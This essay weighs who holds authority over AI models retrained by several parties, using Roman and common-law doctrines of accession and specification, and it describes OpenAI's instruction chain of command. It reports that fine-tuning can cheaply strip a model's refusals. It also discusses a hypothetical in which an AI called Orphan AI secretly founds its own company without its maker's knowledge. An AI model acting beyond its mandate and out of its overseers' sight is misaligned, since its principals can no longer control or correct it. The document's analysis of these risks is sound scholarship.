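# Who holds legitimate authority over an AI model reshaped by many parties

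## How one model comes to have several makers

Legitimate authority over an AI model is a right to direct the model's behaviour that other people have good reason to accept. When a single company trains a model, runs it on its own computers and sells access to the answers, there is little doubt that the company gives the directions, whether or not they are good. For many models now, one company does the original training, another retrains the model for a narrower purpose, and a hospital or a bank then uses it under its own instructions. All three have shaped what the model does, but they may want incompatible things from it, and each can blame the others if it does harm. Whose instructions should such a model follow when they conflict, and who should answer for what it does?

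The base developer trains the original model. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further, changing the model itself. A deployer puts a model to work in a product or organisation and sets its standing instructions. One company can do all three, and writers use these terms differently. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the firm that adapts a model for a particular use the "deployer" and the organisation that puts it to work the "user". They point out that the European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" for the latter organisation, which is close to the definition given here. The Act calls the party with the main legal duties, normally the system's developer, the "provider".

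### Training, retraining and instructing

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. They set the strength of the connections between the model's internal nodes and determine how the model responds to a given input. Software sets the weights during training. It feeds the model an example, measures how far the output was from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has about 117 billion weights, and the file fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip. Anyone who has the file can copy it like any other.

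Pretraining comes first and costs by far the most. The base developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and for text the task is always to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has had no particular training in answering questions helpfully or refusing them.

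Fine-tuning takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects examples of the behaviour it wants, such as questions paired with good answers, and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, the trainer scores them, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The scores may reflect human raters' preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

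Base developers nearly always fine-tune their models before releasing them. OpenAI, for example, trained the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of requests. A fine-tuner who picks up such a model therefore inherits habits that came from earlier fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can remove them.

It is tempting to picture those habits as a safety filter bolted onto a neutral core. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, lists this among the mistakes that people commonly make. Instruction training and reinforcement learning alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so two variants of one base model can behave quite differently although they share all their pretraining. It follows that after ordinary fine-tuning there is no place in the file where the base developer's work stops and the fine-tuner's begins. (A partial exception is the adapter,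 a small add-on file of weights that a fine-tuner trains separately and loads alongside the original, which stays as it was.)

Fine-tuning can also be cheap. Bengio and colleagues mention that fine-tuning one capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting its pretraining, and some researchers have got strong results from as few as 1,000 examples. A fine-tuner may therefore change what a model will and will not do for a tiny fraction of what the base developer spent. This difference matters for any claim to authority based on how much each party put in.

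The deployer usually does not train the model. It writes a system prompt, which is text that the software places before every conversation to tell the model its job, whom it serves and what to avoid. It may also add filters that block certain inputs or outputs, connect the model to a database, or let it operate other software. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish the model from the finished system. They class GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other features. Lin notes that one base model can support qualitatively different systems depending on what the deployer adds. These additions do not change the model's weights, so if the deployer deletes its system prompt, the model is the same as before.

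Researchers who trace which models were built on which need to define a derived model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and trained them further, merged them with others, or quantized them (stored the numbers less precisely to shrink the file). A model that borrows only another's design or code does not count.

By that kind of test, derived models are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, to trace which models were derived from which. One language model from IBM had 146 derivatives, many made by outside developers. The site passed two million public models in 2025, and Hugging Face (2026) says its users, who once mostly downloaded, are increasingly creating things such as fine-tuned models and adapters.

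The largest family is currently Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000 derivatives. A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research gives 151,448 on Hugging Face's site, with roughly 180 to 210 added each day. The lower figure is probably the better guide, but even that overstates how many parties have tried to change a model's behaviour, because it includes quantized copies, which are made mostly for convenience. Still, the numbers are high enough to show that retraining somebody else's model is routine. They also suggest that the chain is often longer than three links. One of the biggest sources of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune versions of other people's models, so a fine-tuner may well be starting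 from a version that someone else has already modified.

### Hosted and open-weight models

How much control each party keeps depends heavily on where the weights are stored. With a hosted model, the base developer keeps the weights on its own computers and customers send requests to it. Customers can write system prompts but cannot access or change the weights. Some developers have also sold fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies the examples and the developer keeps the altered weights. In both cases, the developer can monitor use, update the model or withdraw it.

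A government can also restrict access to a hosted model. In the summer of 2026 the United States briefly barred overseas access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Access began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted its controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). In the meantime, customers abroad had no copy of the weights to run themselves.

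Anyone may download, run and retrain the weights of an open-weight model, subject to a licence. Bengio and colleagues observe that once the base developer releases such a model, nobody can recall it, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where no one is monitoring. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that a determined attacker could retrain the models to get past their refusals, and that it would have no way to add protections afterwards or revoke access. It also expected other organisations to make their own decisions about keeping their systems safe.

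The licence remains and may give the base developer grounds to sue, but it does not physically stop someone in another country from running the file.

A fine-tuner that hosts its derived model for customers can change it or shut it off, just as a base developer can. If it instead gives a deployer a copy of the weights, the deployer alone decides whether that copy keeps running.

### Four things that can come apart

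Whether a party can switch a model off is a separate question from whether anyone ought to defer to that party. Four ideas that people tend to confuse need to be distinguished here.

Instruction priority, also called the instruction hierarchy, is the order in which a model obeys different parties when their instructions conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models keep to this order, distinguishes it from plain instruction-following, which is only whether a model does as it is told. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) numbers the levels from $L_0$, the highest, downwards. If an instruction at level $L_j$ conflicts with one at level $L_i$, and $i < j$, the model must follow $L_i$; if the two are compatible, it follows both. The paper uses five levels: the platform's rules, the system prompt,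 settings for the individual user, the user's messages, and text from documents or tools. The model must therefore handle conflicts correctly between ten pairs of levels.

Companies write such orders for their own products. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's "chain of command" among OpenAI, developers and users. ("Developers" here are businesses that build on the model, so they are mostly deployers.) At the top is a small set of hard rules that nobody below can override. For example, the model refuses to help make a bomb however the user phrases the request. Most of the other rules are defaults, which give way when somebody asks for something else. For example, the model normally avoids abusing people, but a user can ask for a mocking "roast". In an earlier version of the specification itself, OpenAI (2025) said the model should generally obey users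 and developers, except in certain categories, where it should refuse or give a safer answer.

None of these rankings includes the fine-tuner. The gpt-oss models rank messages as system, then developer, user, assistant and tool, with no place for a company that retrained the weights. In one sense a fine-tuner doesn't need a place, because it sends the model no messages at run time. Its training changes how the model handles everyone else's messages, and can also change how the model ranks them.

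Accountability is the duty to explain a model's behaviour, correct it and pay for the harm it does. This duty holds between people and organisations, and it need not follow the order in which the model obeys them. It is hard to assign partly because each party knows different things. Reed and colleagues describe developers who know their model's weak points but not how others will use it, and organisations at the end of the chain that know how they will use the model but not its weak points. The firms that adapt the model in between are often smaller and less technically able than the developer, yet they fit it to the settings where harm occurs. A risk can also come from the way two parties' contributions interact, and neither may have been able to foresee it.

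Ownership is a set of legal rights to use a thing, exclude others from it and transfer it. A base developer that releases weights does not necessarily give up these rights. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, together with a usage policy. The effect of retraining on these rights is less obvious. The legal doctrines of accession and specification already address a version of this problem in deciding who owns a thing that one person has made with another's materials.

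Finally, legitimate authority needs a reason that the other parties could accept. OpenAI offers one for its chain of command. It says that if it trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding morality for a vast number of people, and it would rather respect their autonomy. Whether or not readers find this convincing, it is an argument about who should decide, unlike the mere fact that a model obeys OpenAI first.

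One party can own a model while others control its instructions, answer for its mistakes, or have the best claim to decide what it does in a particular case. Suppose an airline puts a chatbot on its website. The base developer may own the weights. The airline's system prompt may take priority over passengers' instructions. The firm that fine-tuned the model may have agreed by contract to fix its mistakes and pay for them. And if a passenger mentions a medical condition while asking about a seat, she may well have the best claim to decide whether the chatbot passes that on.

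### An invented case: the clinic

A harder case, also invented, involves three parties. Firm A, a base developer, trains a language model and teaches it to refuse all requests for advice on drug doses. A then releases it as an open-weight model under a licence that lets others retrain it. Firm B, a fine-tuner, wants to sell to clinics, which have little use for a medical assistant that won't discuss doses. B retrains A's model on dosing questions and answers until it stops refusing, then sells copies of the derived model. Clinic C, the deployer, buys a copy, runs it on its own machines, and uses the system prompt to instruct it to give dosing advice only to staff.

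A patient left alone in a consulting room types a question into the terminal. The model answers with the wrong dose, and the patient takes it and falls ill.

A's position is realistic. OpenAI says the gpt-oss models are not intended for diagnosing or treating disease, and it released them in a form that lets anyone adapt them.

A's rule was never to advise on doses, B's was to advise when asked, and C's was to advise staff only. Either A's rule or C's would have kept the dose from the patient. But the model never had all three rules to compare, because A's had existed only as a trained habit, which B had trained away months earlier. C's rule was in the system prompt, but the model did not follow it. Perhaps the model had no way to tell a patient from a nurse, or B's retraining had weakened its tendency to follow system prompts, or A had never made that tendency strong enough. The error in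 the dose could have come from B's examples or from A's pretraining. Only C could have switched off that copy of the model.

Whose rule should have won? And who should explain the mistake, correct the model and pay the patient?

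## How the law decides who owns transformed materials

For about two thousand years, judges and jurists have had to decide who owns the product when one person makes something valuable from another's materials. Owning a product is different from having the authority to direct it, and products such as wine can't follow instructions. But these disputes are much like the clinic's, because one party supplied the material, another made it more useful, and each has a plausible claim to the result.

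Under accession, whatever someone adds to a principal thing belongs to the owner of the principal thing. A house belongs to the owner of the ground, even if the builder used another man's beams, and a shrub belongs to the owner of the soil once it has taken root. The addition may be worth more than the principal thing. *The Institutes of Justinian*, a textbook to which the emperor gave the force of law in 533, gives the example of a man who weaves another's more valuable purple into his own cloth. The purple becomes part of the cloth.

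Under the doctrine of specification, a person who makes a new kind of thing from someone else's materials may become its owner. The standard example is wine made from someone else's grapes, which are used up in the process. In accession, by contrast, the principal thing remains and something is added to it.

Confusion is the mixing of goods of the same kind, such as two farmers' grain, so that nobody can tell whose is whose. The owners normally each own a share of the mixture.

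Judges have not always distinguished specification from accession. In *Reader v. Moody* (1856), a North Carolina case about shingles, Nash described specification as a branch of accession, and other American judges use "accession" for both.

### Wine from another's grapes

Roman jurists of the first century split into two schools over the wine. The Sabinians gave it to the owner of the grapes, because nobody can make anything without material. The Proculians gave it to the maker. Their reason, which Waghorn, in *Specificatio's Raw Materials*, quotes from the Roman texts, was that a thing just made had belonged to no one before. (Some historians trace the quarrel to philosophy: the Stoics gave first place to matter, and Aristotle to form.)

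Justinian took a middle course. If someone can turn the product back into its materials, it belongs to the owner of the materials; otherwise, it belongs to the maker. For example, the owner of gold owns a bowl made from it because a smith can melt the bowl down, but a winemaker owns the wine he makes from someone else's grapes because nobody can turn it back into grapes. If the maker also supplied some of the materials, as when he makes mead from his own wine and another man's honey, Justinian had no doubt that the maker owned the mead.

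A judge can apply this rule without deciding what anyone deserves, but it gives some odd results. If a sculptor casts a figure in your bronze, you own the figure, but if the sculptor carves the same figure from your marble, the sculptor owns it, because bronze can be melted back down and carved marble can't be turned back into a block.

Justinian also decided two very similar cases in opposite ways. If Titius writes a poem on your parchment, you own the poem along with the parchment, even if he wrote it in letters of gold. If he paints a picture on your board, he owns the board. Justinian thought it absurd to treat a painting by Apelles, the most celebrated painter of antiquity, as an accessory to a worthless plank. The same reasoning seems to apply to the poem, and an earlier Roman jurist had already remarked that the difference had hardly any good reason behind it.

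In both cases, the winner had to pay for the other person's contribution. If you sued to recover your parchment from a poet who had written on it in good faith, you would lose unless you offered to pay for the writing. A painter who sued for the picture had to offer the price of the board. Roman law therefore already separated the question of who gets the thing from the question of who gets paid.

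### Burnt and unburnt bricks

American judges adopted the Roman examples and found that the examples settled less than they seemed to. In Louisville, a landowner named Preston won a boundary lawsuit that gave him a lot where a brick-maker named Lampton had his yard. The yard held some bricks that Lampton had fired and others that he had only moulded, all made from clay that turned out to be Preston's. Preston kept all the bricks. After both men died, Lampton's executors sued Preston's for the value of the bricks.

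In *Lampton's Executors v. Preston's Executors* (1829), Mills applied Justinian's test and awarded every brick to Preston's side, because even a fired brick can eventually dissolve into soil. Lampton's lawyers asked the court to reconsider, arguing that a chemist could separate mead into wine and honey more easily than turn hard bricks into land. They also gave the example of a man who makes lace worth $1,000 from a dollar's worth of someone else's flax. Anyone could unravel the lace, they argued, but nobody would give all of it to the owner of the flax.

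New judges had joined the court by then, and one of them, Robertson, reached a different result. He concluded that the unfired bricks were still clay and belonged to Preston, who had to pay for the moulding. The fired bricks were Lampton's, in his view, because they could no longer be used as clay and were worth far more than the clay in them. A million might be worth $5,000, while the clay was worth a trifling sum. Robertson admitted that nobody could say exactly how large the disproportion had to be. There was little guidance beyond the expectation that a judge would recognize an extreme case.

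By this point, reversibility had come to depend on cost. Almost anything can be reversed with enough time and chemicals, so the useful question is whether anyone would sensibly do it.

### Trees made into hoops

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871) concerned 158,000 barrel hoops that George Wetherbee had made from ash trees on land belonging to George Green and two others. Wetherbee had bought the timber from Sumner, who used to own the land jointly with Green and had Green's authority to sell. But Sumner had already transferred his share to the other two owners. Wetherbee said he knew nothing of the transfer and had obtained a summary of the title, which still listed Green and Sumner as owners.

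The standing trees were worth $25 and the hoops nearly $700. The trial judge refused to hear Wetherbee's evidence and the landowners won.

Cooley wrote in the supreme court's judgment that this would be unjust to both sides. It would cost an honest man twenty or thirty times the value of what he had taken and overpay the owners by the same amount. Courts impose such penalties on people who do wrong recklessly or on purpose. Otherwise, they aim to compensate for the loss.

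Cooley then considered the tests in the older cases. Some judges had asked whether one could still recognise the material by sight. But a man might easily trace his piece of wood into a church organ, and that would not entitle him to the organ. Chemical or mechanical change was also a poor guide, because a thing can change completely while gaining hardly any value. Cooley gave most weight to how much each side's property or labour had contributed to the finished article. If the increase in price is a fair measure of Wetherbee's work, his work accounted for about 96 per cent of the value of the hoops.

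The court ordered a new trial, at which Wetherbee could try to prove his good faith. If he succeeded, the hoops would be his, and the owners could claim damages for the trespass.

Six years later the same judge, Cooley, considered a smaller change in *Isle Royale Mining Co. v. Hertin* (1877). A mining company's neighbours had mistaken a boundary, cut the company's trees, and stacked the logs by a lake as cord wood worth a little under $3 a cord. The company took the wood and disposed of it, and the neighbours brought a claim. According to Lexplug's summary of the case, they were entitled neither to the wood nor to pay for their work, although their mistake was honest.

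Taken together, these decisions make an honest worker's rights depend sharply on how much value he adds. He may keep everything and pay only for what he took if he multiplies the material's value many times, but he may get nothing if he adds a moderate amount. The Kentucky court had been kinder when it made Preston pay for the moulding.

### Corn taken on purpose

Wetherbee said he thought he had permission, but two distillers in New York may have known they had none when they made whiskey from corn that belonged to a man named Wood. Wood's creditors had the whiskey seized to pay his debts, and the distillers sued, claiming it was theirs. The defendants offered to prove that the distillers had known whose corn it was, but the trial judge would not hear the evidence.

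In *Silsbury & Calkins v. McCoon & Sherman* (1847), Bronson agreed with the trial judge. Blackstone's *Commentaries*, the standard account of English law, gave the product to the maker with no exception for people who knowingly took material that wasn't theirs, and Bronson saw no reason to add one. He thought that someone who wrongfully took iron ore and turned it into watch springs worth a thousand times as much should pay damages, but that taking all the springs would punish him too heavily and give the ore's owner far more than he had lost. Bronson also worried that an owner who could follow corn into whiskey could follow it "so long as matter endures".

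The state's highest court reversed this decision in 1850 in *Silsbury & Calkins v. McCoon & Sherman*. Judge Ruggles held that a person who knowingly takes another's goods gains no title to them, whatever he turns them into. Witnesses could trace Wood's corn into whiskey as well as they could trace gold into a cup. Bronson's rule also had the absurd result that a thief could keep the value added by his work while an innocent buyer lost the value added by his. A thief who smelted stolen ore into iron would have made a new kind of thing, so he would owe only the value of the ore. But an honest buyer who made the stolen iron into cutlery would owe the full value of the cutlery, because it was still iron.

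Ruggles also observed that, under the common law, a man who deliberately mixed his hay with his neighbour's lost all of it to the neighbour. It would be strange to treat a thief who distilled what he stole more leniently. The court sent the case back so that a jury could hear evidence of what the distillers had known.

Bronson's argument about proportion is essentially the one that Cooley accepted for Wetherbee, but the decisions are compatible because Cooley expressly left knowing wrongdoers aside. The New York court also wanted to deter theft. If a thief can keep the product and pay for the materials, he can force a sale on an owner who never wanted to sell. Waghorn is not persuaded that ownership is the right tool for preventing this. The corn is gone whether or not the taker knew he was doing wrong, and courts can punish a thief through criminal law or extra damages.

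That seems right about what a thief deserves. But it only works if someone catches him and he can pay, so Ruggles's rule still has some merit.

### Comparing the work with the material

Some modern codes have made the comparison of values a rule. Section 950 of the German Civil Code gives ownership of a new movable thing to the person who makes it, unless the work is worth substantially less than the material. Writing and painting both count as work under this section, so poets and painters are now treated alike.

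Suppose a goldsmith takes $1,000 worth of someone else's gold and makes it into a bowl, adding $5,000 worth of craftsmanship. Justinian's rule would give the bowl to the owner of the gold, because it can be melted back down, while section 950 of the German Civil Code would give it to the goldsmith.

Under Art. 726 of Switzerland's civil code, the maker becomes the owner only if the work is worth more than the material. If the material is worth 100 francs and the work 90, the Swiss rule favours the material's owner, while in Germany the maker would have a good argument that 90 is not substantially less than 100. Germany's Section 950 also doesn't require good faith, so even a thief can become the owner. A Swiss court may give the thing back to the original owner if the maker acted in bad faith, however valuable the work.

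The party who loses ownership of the thing can still claim money. Section 951 of the German code lets that party recover payment from whoever gained, under the general rules on unjust enrichment, but not require anyone to undo the work. The Swiss article also preserves claims for damages and unjust enrichment. American courts usually set the amount an honest maker owed at the value of the material when he took it. Under both codes, and in the American cases on honest makers, a judge can therefore give the thing to the party with the better claim and make that party pay the other.

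### What consent changes

In all the American disputes, the owner denied having agreed to the work. Someone who uses material with the owner's permission is not a thief, so the rule in the whiskey case does not apply, and the two can agree in advance on who will own the product. Waghorn therefore treats specification as a default rule for cases where the parties have not made their own arrangement.

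Wetherbee's other defence was that Sumner's permission had been valid all along. Cooley thought it might have been, because the transfer of Sumner's share did not automatically cancel the authority Green had given Sumner. Owners may withdraw their consent, but that does not make someone a trespasser for what they already did in reliance on it. If courts applied that principle to AI, a base developer could not change its licence and then treat retraining done under the old one as theft.

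Most modern cases concern suppliers who sell on credit. Under a retention-of-title clause, the supplier owns the goods until the buyer pays for them. If the buyer goes bankrupt before paying, the supplier can take the goods back instead of claiming payment alongside the other creditors. Disputes arise when the buyer has already turned the goods into something else.

In *Borden v. Scottish Timber* (1979), which Waghorn discusses, the buyer had used the supplier's resin to make chipboard. Their contract let the supplier keep ownership of the resin but did not mention the chipboard. The English Court of Appeal held that the resin ceased to exist when it was made into chipboard, so the supplier's title ended and the chipboard belonged to the buyer.

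Textbooks often cite this case as proof that in England the maker owns a new thing, but Waghorn thinks it proves less. By the time of the appeal, the supplier had stopped arguing that it owned a share of the chipboard, so the judges did not have to decide the point. The supplier had also authorised the manufacture, so the result may rest on an unspoken agreement that the buyer would own the boards. A judge in a later case, about blended oil, raised both doubts. Waghorn concludes that English law has no clear default rule.

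English courts accept in principle that the supplier could have claimed the chipboard in the contract, but they read such clauses narrowly. They usually treat them as creating a charge, meaning a right to be paid out of the product up to the amount of the debt. In one case, even a contract that called the finished goods the supplier's "sole and absolute property" did not give the supplier ownership. The judges mainly worry about a windfall, in which a supplier owed £100 for resin would get £1,000 worth of boards.

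German suppliers have another way to help ensure they get paid. Their contracts commonly state that the factory processes the goods on the supplier's behalf, which makes the supplier the "maker" under section 950. German courts generally give effect to these clauses, although scholars have long disputed whether private parties should be able to decide by contract who counts as the maker. An earlier version of the idea appears in the whiskey case, where Ruggles quoted a commentator on Roman law who treated a man who knowingly used another's material as if he had made the product in the owner's name. That fiction served to punish thieves.

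Firm A in the clinic case is much closer to the resin supplier than to Wood. It released its model for others to retrain, so Firm B did nothing wrong merely by retraining it. Whether A kept any rights over the derived model would depend first on the licence.

### Why the maker should ever win

Waghorn counts four tests that lawyers have proposed for whether someone has made a new thing: whether the material has been transformed, gained value, changed chemically, or become impossible to restore. Waghorn argues that lawyers are unlikely to agree on these tests until they agree on why the maker should own a new thing.

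Merrill, in *Accession and Original Ownership* (2009), defends accession as a rule that people can apply with little effort. Accession gives a new resource to the owner of the existing property most prominently connected to it. For example, a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and a passer-by can work this out without consulting records. The owner also has a reason to look after the cow well, because the resulting gains and losses fall on them.

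This is convincing for calves but less helpful for the hoops, where the trees and the labour are both fairly prominent. An economist might add that having a single owner costs less than having two who must cooperate, and that the maker probably values the product more, having chosen to make it. But Waghorn replies that giving everything to the owner of the material would also produce a single owner, and would spare the courts from deciding whether a thing is new. Without evidence about the actual costs, we cannot tell which rule is more efficient.

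David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that when two people's property becomes inseparable, our imagination attaches the lesser part to the greater, so we give the whole to the owner of the greater part. But prominence is hard to judge because a part can seem greater for unrelated reasons: it may last longer, be worth more, catch the eye, take up more room, or be better able to exist on its own. Hume cited the parchment and the painted board as inconsistent decisions, and held that when these qualities are evenly balanced between the parts, human nature does not settle who owns the whole, so each country's law must.

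On Hume's view, there may be no underlying fact about which contribution is the principal one, and I think court decisions support him.

The moral argument for the maker usually comes from John Locke. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), Locke held that people own their labour, and that by mixing it with something from nature they make that thing their own. But Locke's examples were things nobody yet owned, such as apples, whereas the grapes already belong to someone. Waghorn points out that if joining what is yours to a thing gives you a claim on it, the owner of the grapes has a claim too, so the argument would seem to support sharing. Waghorn also objects that labour is something people do to an object, not an ingredient of it like the eggs a cook mixes with flour. A simpler argument, that the maker deserves a reward, shows only that someone should pay the maker, and a court could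 match the payment to the effort.

Waghorn's own defence of the maker starts from people's projects. Someone who finds a neat pile of fish on a riverbank has a reason to leave it alone, because somebody is evidently in the middle of doing something with it. A person who has made a thing usually has plans for it too, and interference would wreck them. If the maker has turned another person's grapes into wine, the owner can no longer use the grapes as he had planned. Giving him the wine would not rescue his plans, and money can compensate him. The best test of newness is therefore whether the product can still serve the material's uses.

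This is probably the most useful of the justifications, because it leads to a test that somebody could apply. It is weakest where the maker has produced exactly what the owner was going to make. The change then doesn't disrupt the owner's plans, and Waghorn accepts that the argument no longer applies. The argument also assumes that making the new thing uses up the old one, which is true of grapes but not of a file that can be copied.

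Waghorn limits the analysis to tangible things and leaves out intellectual property. Whether the old doctrines can extend further is an open question, though Lee, in *The Accession Insight and Patent Infringement Remedies* (2011), proposes applying them to patents. If an infringer has substantially improved on a patented technology, Lee would have the court require it to pay the patent holder a continuing royalty rather than order it to stop. The improver would keep control of the improvement, much as Wetherbee would keep his hoops and pay for the trees.

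### Five tests

The cases and codes supply five tests that one can put to a derived model.

| Test | Question | Answer that favours the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Is the product a different kind of thing, with different uses from the material? | Yes |
| Reversibility | Could someone return the product to its earlier state at a sensible cost? | No |
| Relative contribution | How much of the product's value comes from the maker, and how much from the material? | Mostly from the maker |
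| Good faith | Did the maker honestly believe they had a right to use the material? | Yes |
| Consent | What did the owner allow, and did the parties agree who would own the product? | The owner allowed the work and kept no claim to the product |

It makes sense for a judge to start with consent, because a clear agreement about who owns the product may settle the case. Good faith comes next in New York, where someone who knowingly takes another's material loses regardless of the other factors, but it hardly matters under section 950. Novelty, reversibility and relative contribution often favor the same party, as they did for the hoops, but they can conflict. A goldsmith's bowl is a new thing that owes most of its value to the goldsmith's work, yet it can be melted back into gold, which favors the gold's owner.

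## The case for the base developer

A base developer can argue from accession that its model is the principal thing and that all later training is an addition to it. The clinic's model gets its grasp of English, chemistry and anatomy from Firm A's pretraining. Firm B only taught it to answer one kind of question that A had taught it to refuse. If a landowner owns the house that someone else builds on the land, A should keep the final say over the model, however many firms have worked on it since.

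Cooley's test of relative contribution strongly favours A if a court counts what each party spent, because pretraining costs vastly more than fine-tuning. But Cooley compared market values, which may favour B. Anyone can download an open-weight model for nothing, and a clinic that would pay for B's model but has no use for A's might reasonably think that B added all the value.

There is also a practical argument for the base developer's authority. If a base developer's rules applied to every model derived from its own, the public would have one set of rules to read and one company to complain to, whereas hardly anyone could keep track of separate rules from each fine-tuner.

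### An argument from accession

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Frank Fagan (2026) applies accession directly to AI, asking who owns an AI system that another AI system created without human instruction. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody does. Fagan thinks leaving such systems unowned would be a mistake, partly because they could earn money untaxed and undercut competitors that pay tax.

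In his main example, a company called Parent, Inc. builds a program, Orphan AI, to find gaps between existing patents and draft new patents that fill them. Parent also gives it a general instruction to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI sets up its own company, Orphan, Inc., and sells medical diagnostic software based on inventions it has found but not filed patents for. The example assumes the law has changed to allow companies with no humans in charge. Who owns Orphan, Inc.?

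Fagan favours Parent, partly because anyone can trace the connection between Parent and Orphan AI. He borrows Merrill's test of prominent connection but concedes that none of the standard examples fits neatly. A spawned AI can run indefinitely, far from its creator, unlike a calf, which needs its mother, or a crop, which needs soil. It may also have nothing in common with the system that made it, whereas an adaptation of a novel resembles the novel. The closest match is the rule for mixed goods, which favours whoever supplied the more valuable input. Fagan thinks that was Parent, because Orphan AI could have done nothing if Parent had not built it.

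Fagan admits this is not conclusive, since one of Hume's marks of the greater part, a more separate existence, would favour Orphan. He therefore chooses between the two by asking which result leaves society better off. A rule that easily identifies a single owner gives that owner a reason to look after the property and improve it. If Parent expected to lose whatever Orphan AI discovered, it would spend less on developing the program, and some of the inventions might never exist. He also rejects splitting the proceeds, because that would only divide existing value, without the encouragement to invest that full ownership provides.

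Ownership also brings liability. Fagan suggests that courts could hold Parent strictly liable for what Orphan AI does, even if Parent took every reasonable care. If nobody can trace an AI to its maker, he would usually assign ownership to the first party that takes control of it, so that somebody pays its taxes and is liable for the accidents it causes.

Nobody in this story retrains anyone else's model, so the argument doesn't directly cover fine-tuning. Some parts of it apply to fine-tuning better than others.

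The argument from connection is stronger for a derived model, because the model consists of its parent's weights with adjustments. It therefore resembles an adapted novel much more closely than Orphan, Inc. did. Researchers can often trace its ancestry, too. But a merged model has several parents, and a fine-tuner may start from a model that someone else has modified. In those cases, a rule that gives everything to the parent needs a second rule for choosing among the ancestors.

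The argument from incentives is weaker here because B is a company, while Orphan AI is a program that nobody has to reward for working. If A owned everything B made, B would have little reason to make it. The case against splitting the proceeds depends on only one party's investment mattering. When two parties' investments matter, giving everything to A encourages A but discourages B, and somebody would have to find out which effect is larger. Fagan also assumes that Parent and Orphan would exploit the discoveries equally well. That is unlikely to be true of A and B, since A trained its model to avoid the questions that B's customers want to ask.

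A also published its weights. Fagan discusses owners who lose track of an AI or hide their connection to it, but A handed out copies on purpose, so it can hardly claim that it invested expecting sole control. It could still argue that it would never have released the weights if release meant giving up all its say, and that B would then have had nothing to retrain. Whether this is true depends on why companies release weights. They may do it to win customers for other products or to set a standard, and those motives don't obviously require control over what others build.

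### OpenAI's order of authority

A base developer that hosts its own model can train the model to put the developer first, so it doesn't need a court to establish that priority. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is a detailed example. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the five levels of authority that the company adopted in September 2025. Until then, OpenAI had called the top level "platform" and ranked it equally with "system".

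| Level | What belongs there | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's rules for every conversation | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI's further rules | Neither developers nor users |
| Developer | Instructions from the business that builds on the model | Only the levels above |
| User | Users' requests, and defaults such as truthfulness | Developers and users, by explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Defaults on matters such as tone | Developers and users, even by implication |

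The root and system levels contain what OpenAI calls hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions. OpenAI uses them for behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the chain of command, and it adds further safeguards for users under 18. It promises to impose rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it believes they are necessary. Even so, the root level extends beyond physical danger. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section on supporting people's ties to the wider world. The section discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model, and a business that sells an AI companion cannot override it.

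Outside its hard rules, OpenAI readily defers to users and developers. The *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as fundamentally a tool for them, which they should be able to customise as far as is safe and feasible. Some defaults are harder to change than others. A model may pick up a casual tone from the conversation, but it should depart from objectivity, for example by writing a one-sided essay, only if somebody explicitly asks.

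The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, so it regrouped its guidance around five values. The first, faithfulness to human intent, now includes an updated chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI, as the base developer, still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The company also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, as Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

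A variation on OpenAI's example of a user who asks the model for a mocking "roast" shows how the order settles a conflict. A bank has put the model on its website with an instruction never to insult customers, and a customer asks for a roast.

None of the hard rules forbids a rude joke, and OpenAI's default against abusing people gives way when a user asks for something different. But the bank is a developer, and a developer's instruction outranks a user's, so the model should decline when the customer asks for a roast. If the bank deletes its instruction, the model can grant the same request. If the customer wants the roast to include working instructions for a bomb, the model should refuse to give those instructions, whatever the bank has written.

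The models should behave this way, but they don't always. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the Model Spec, teach something inconsistent with it, or fail to cover unusual situations. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes a similar admission about the current version.

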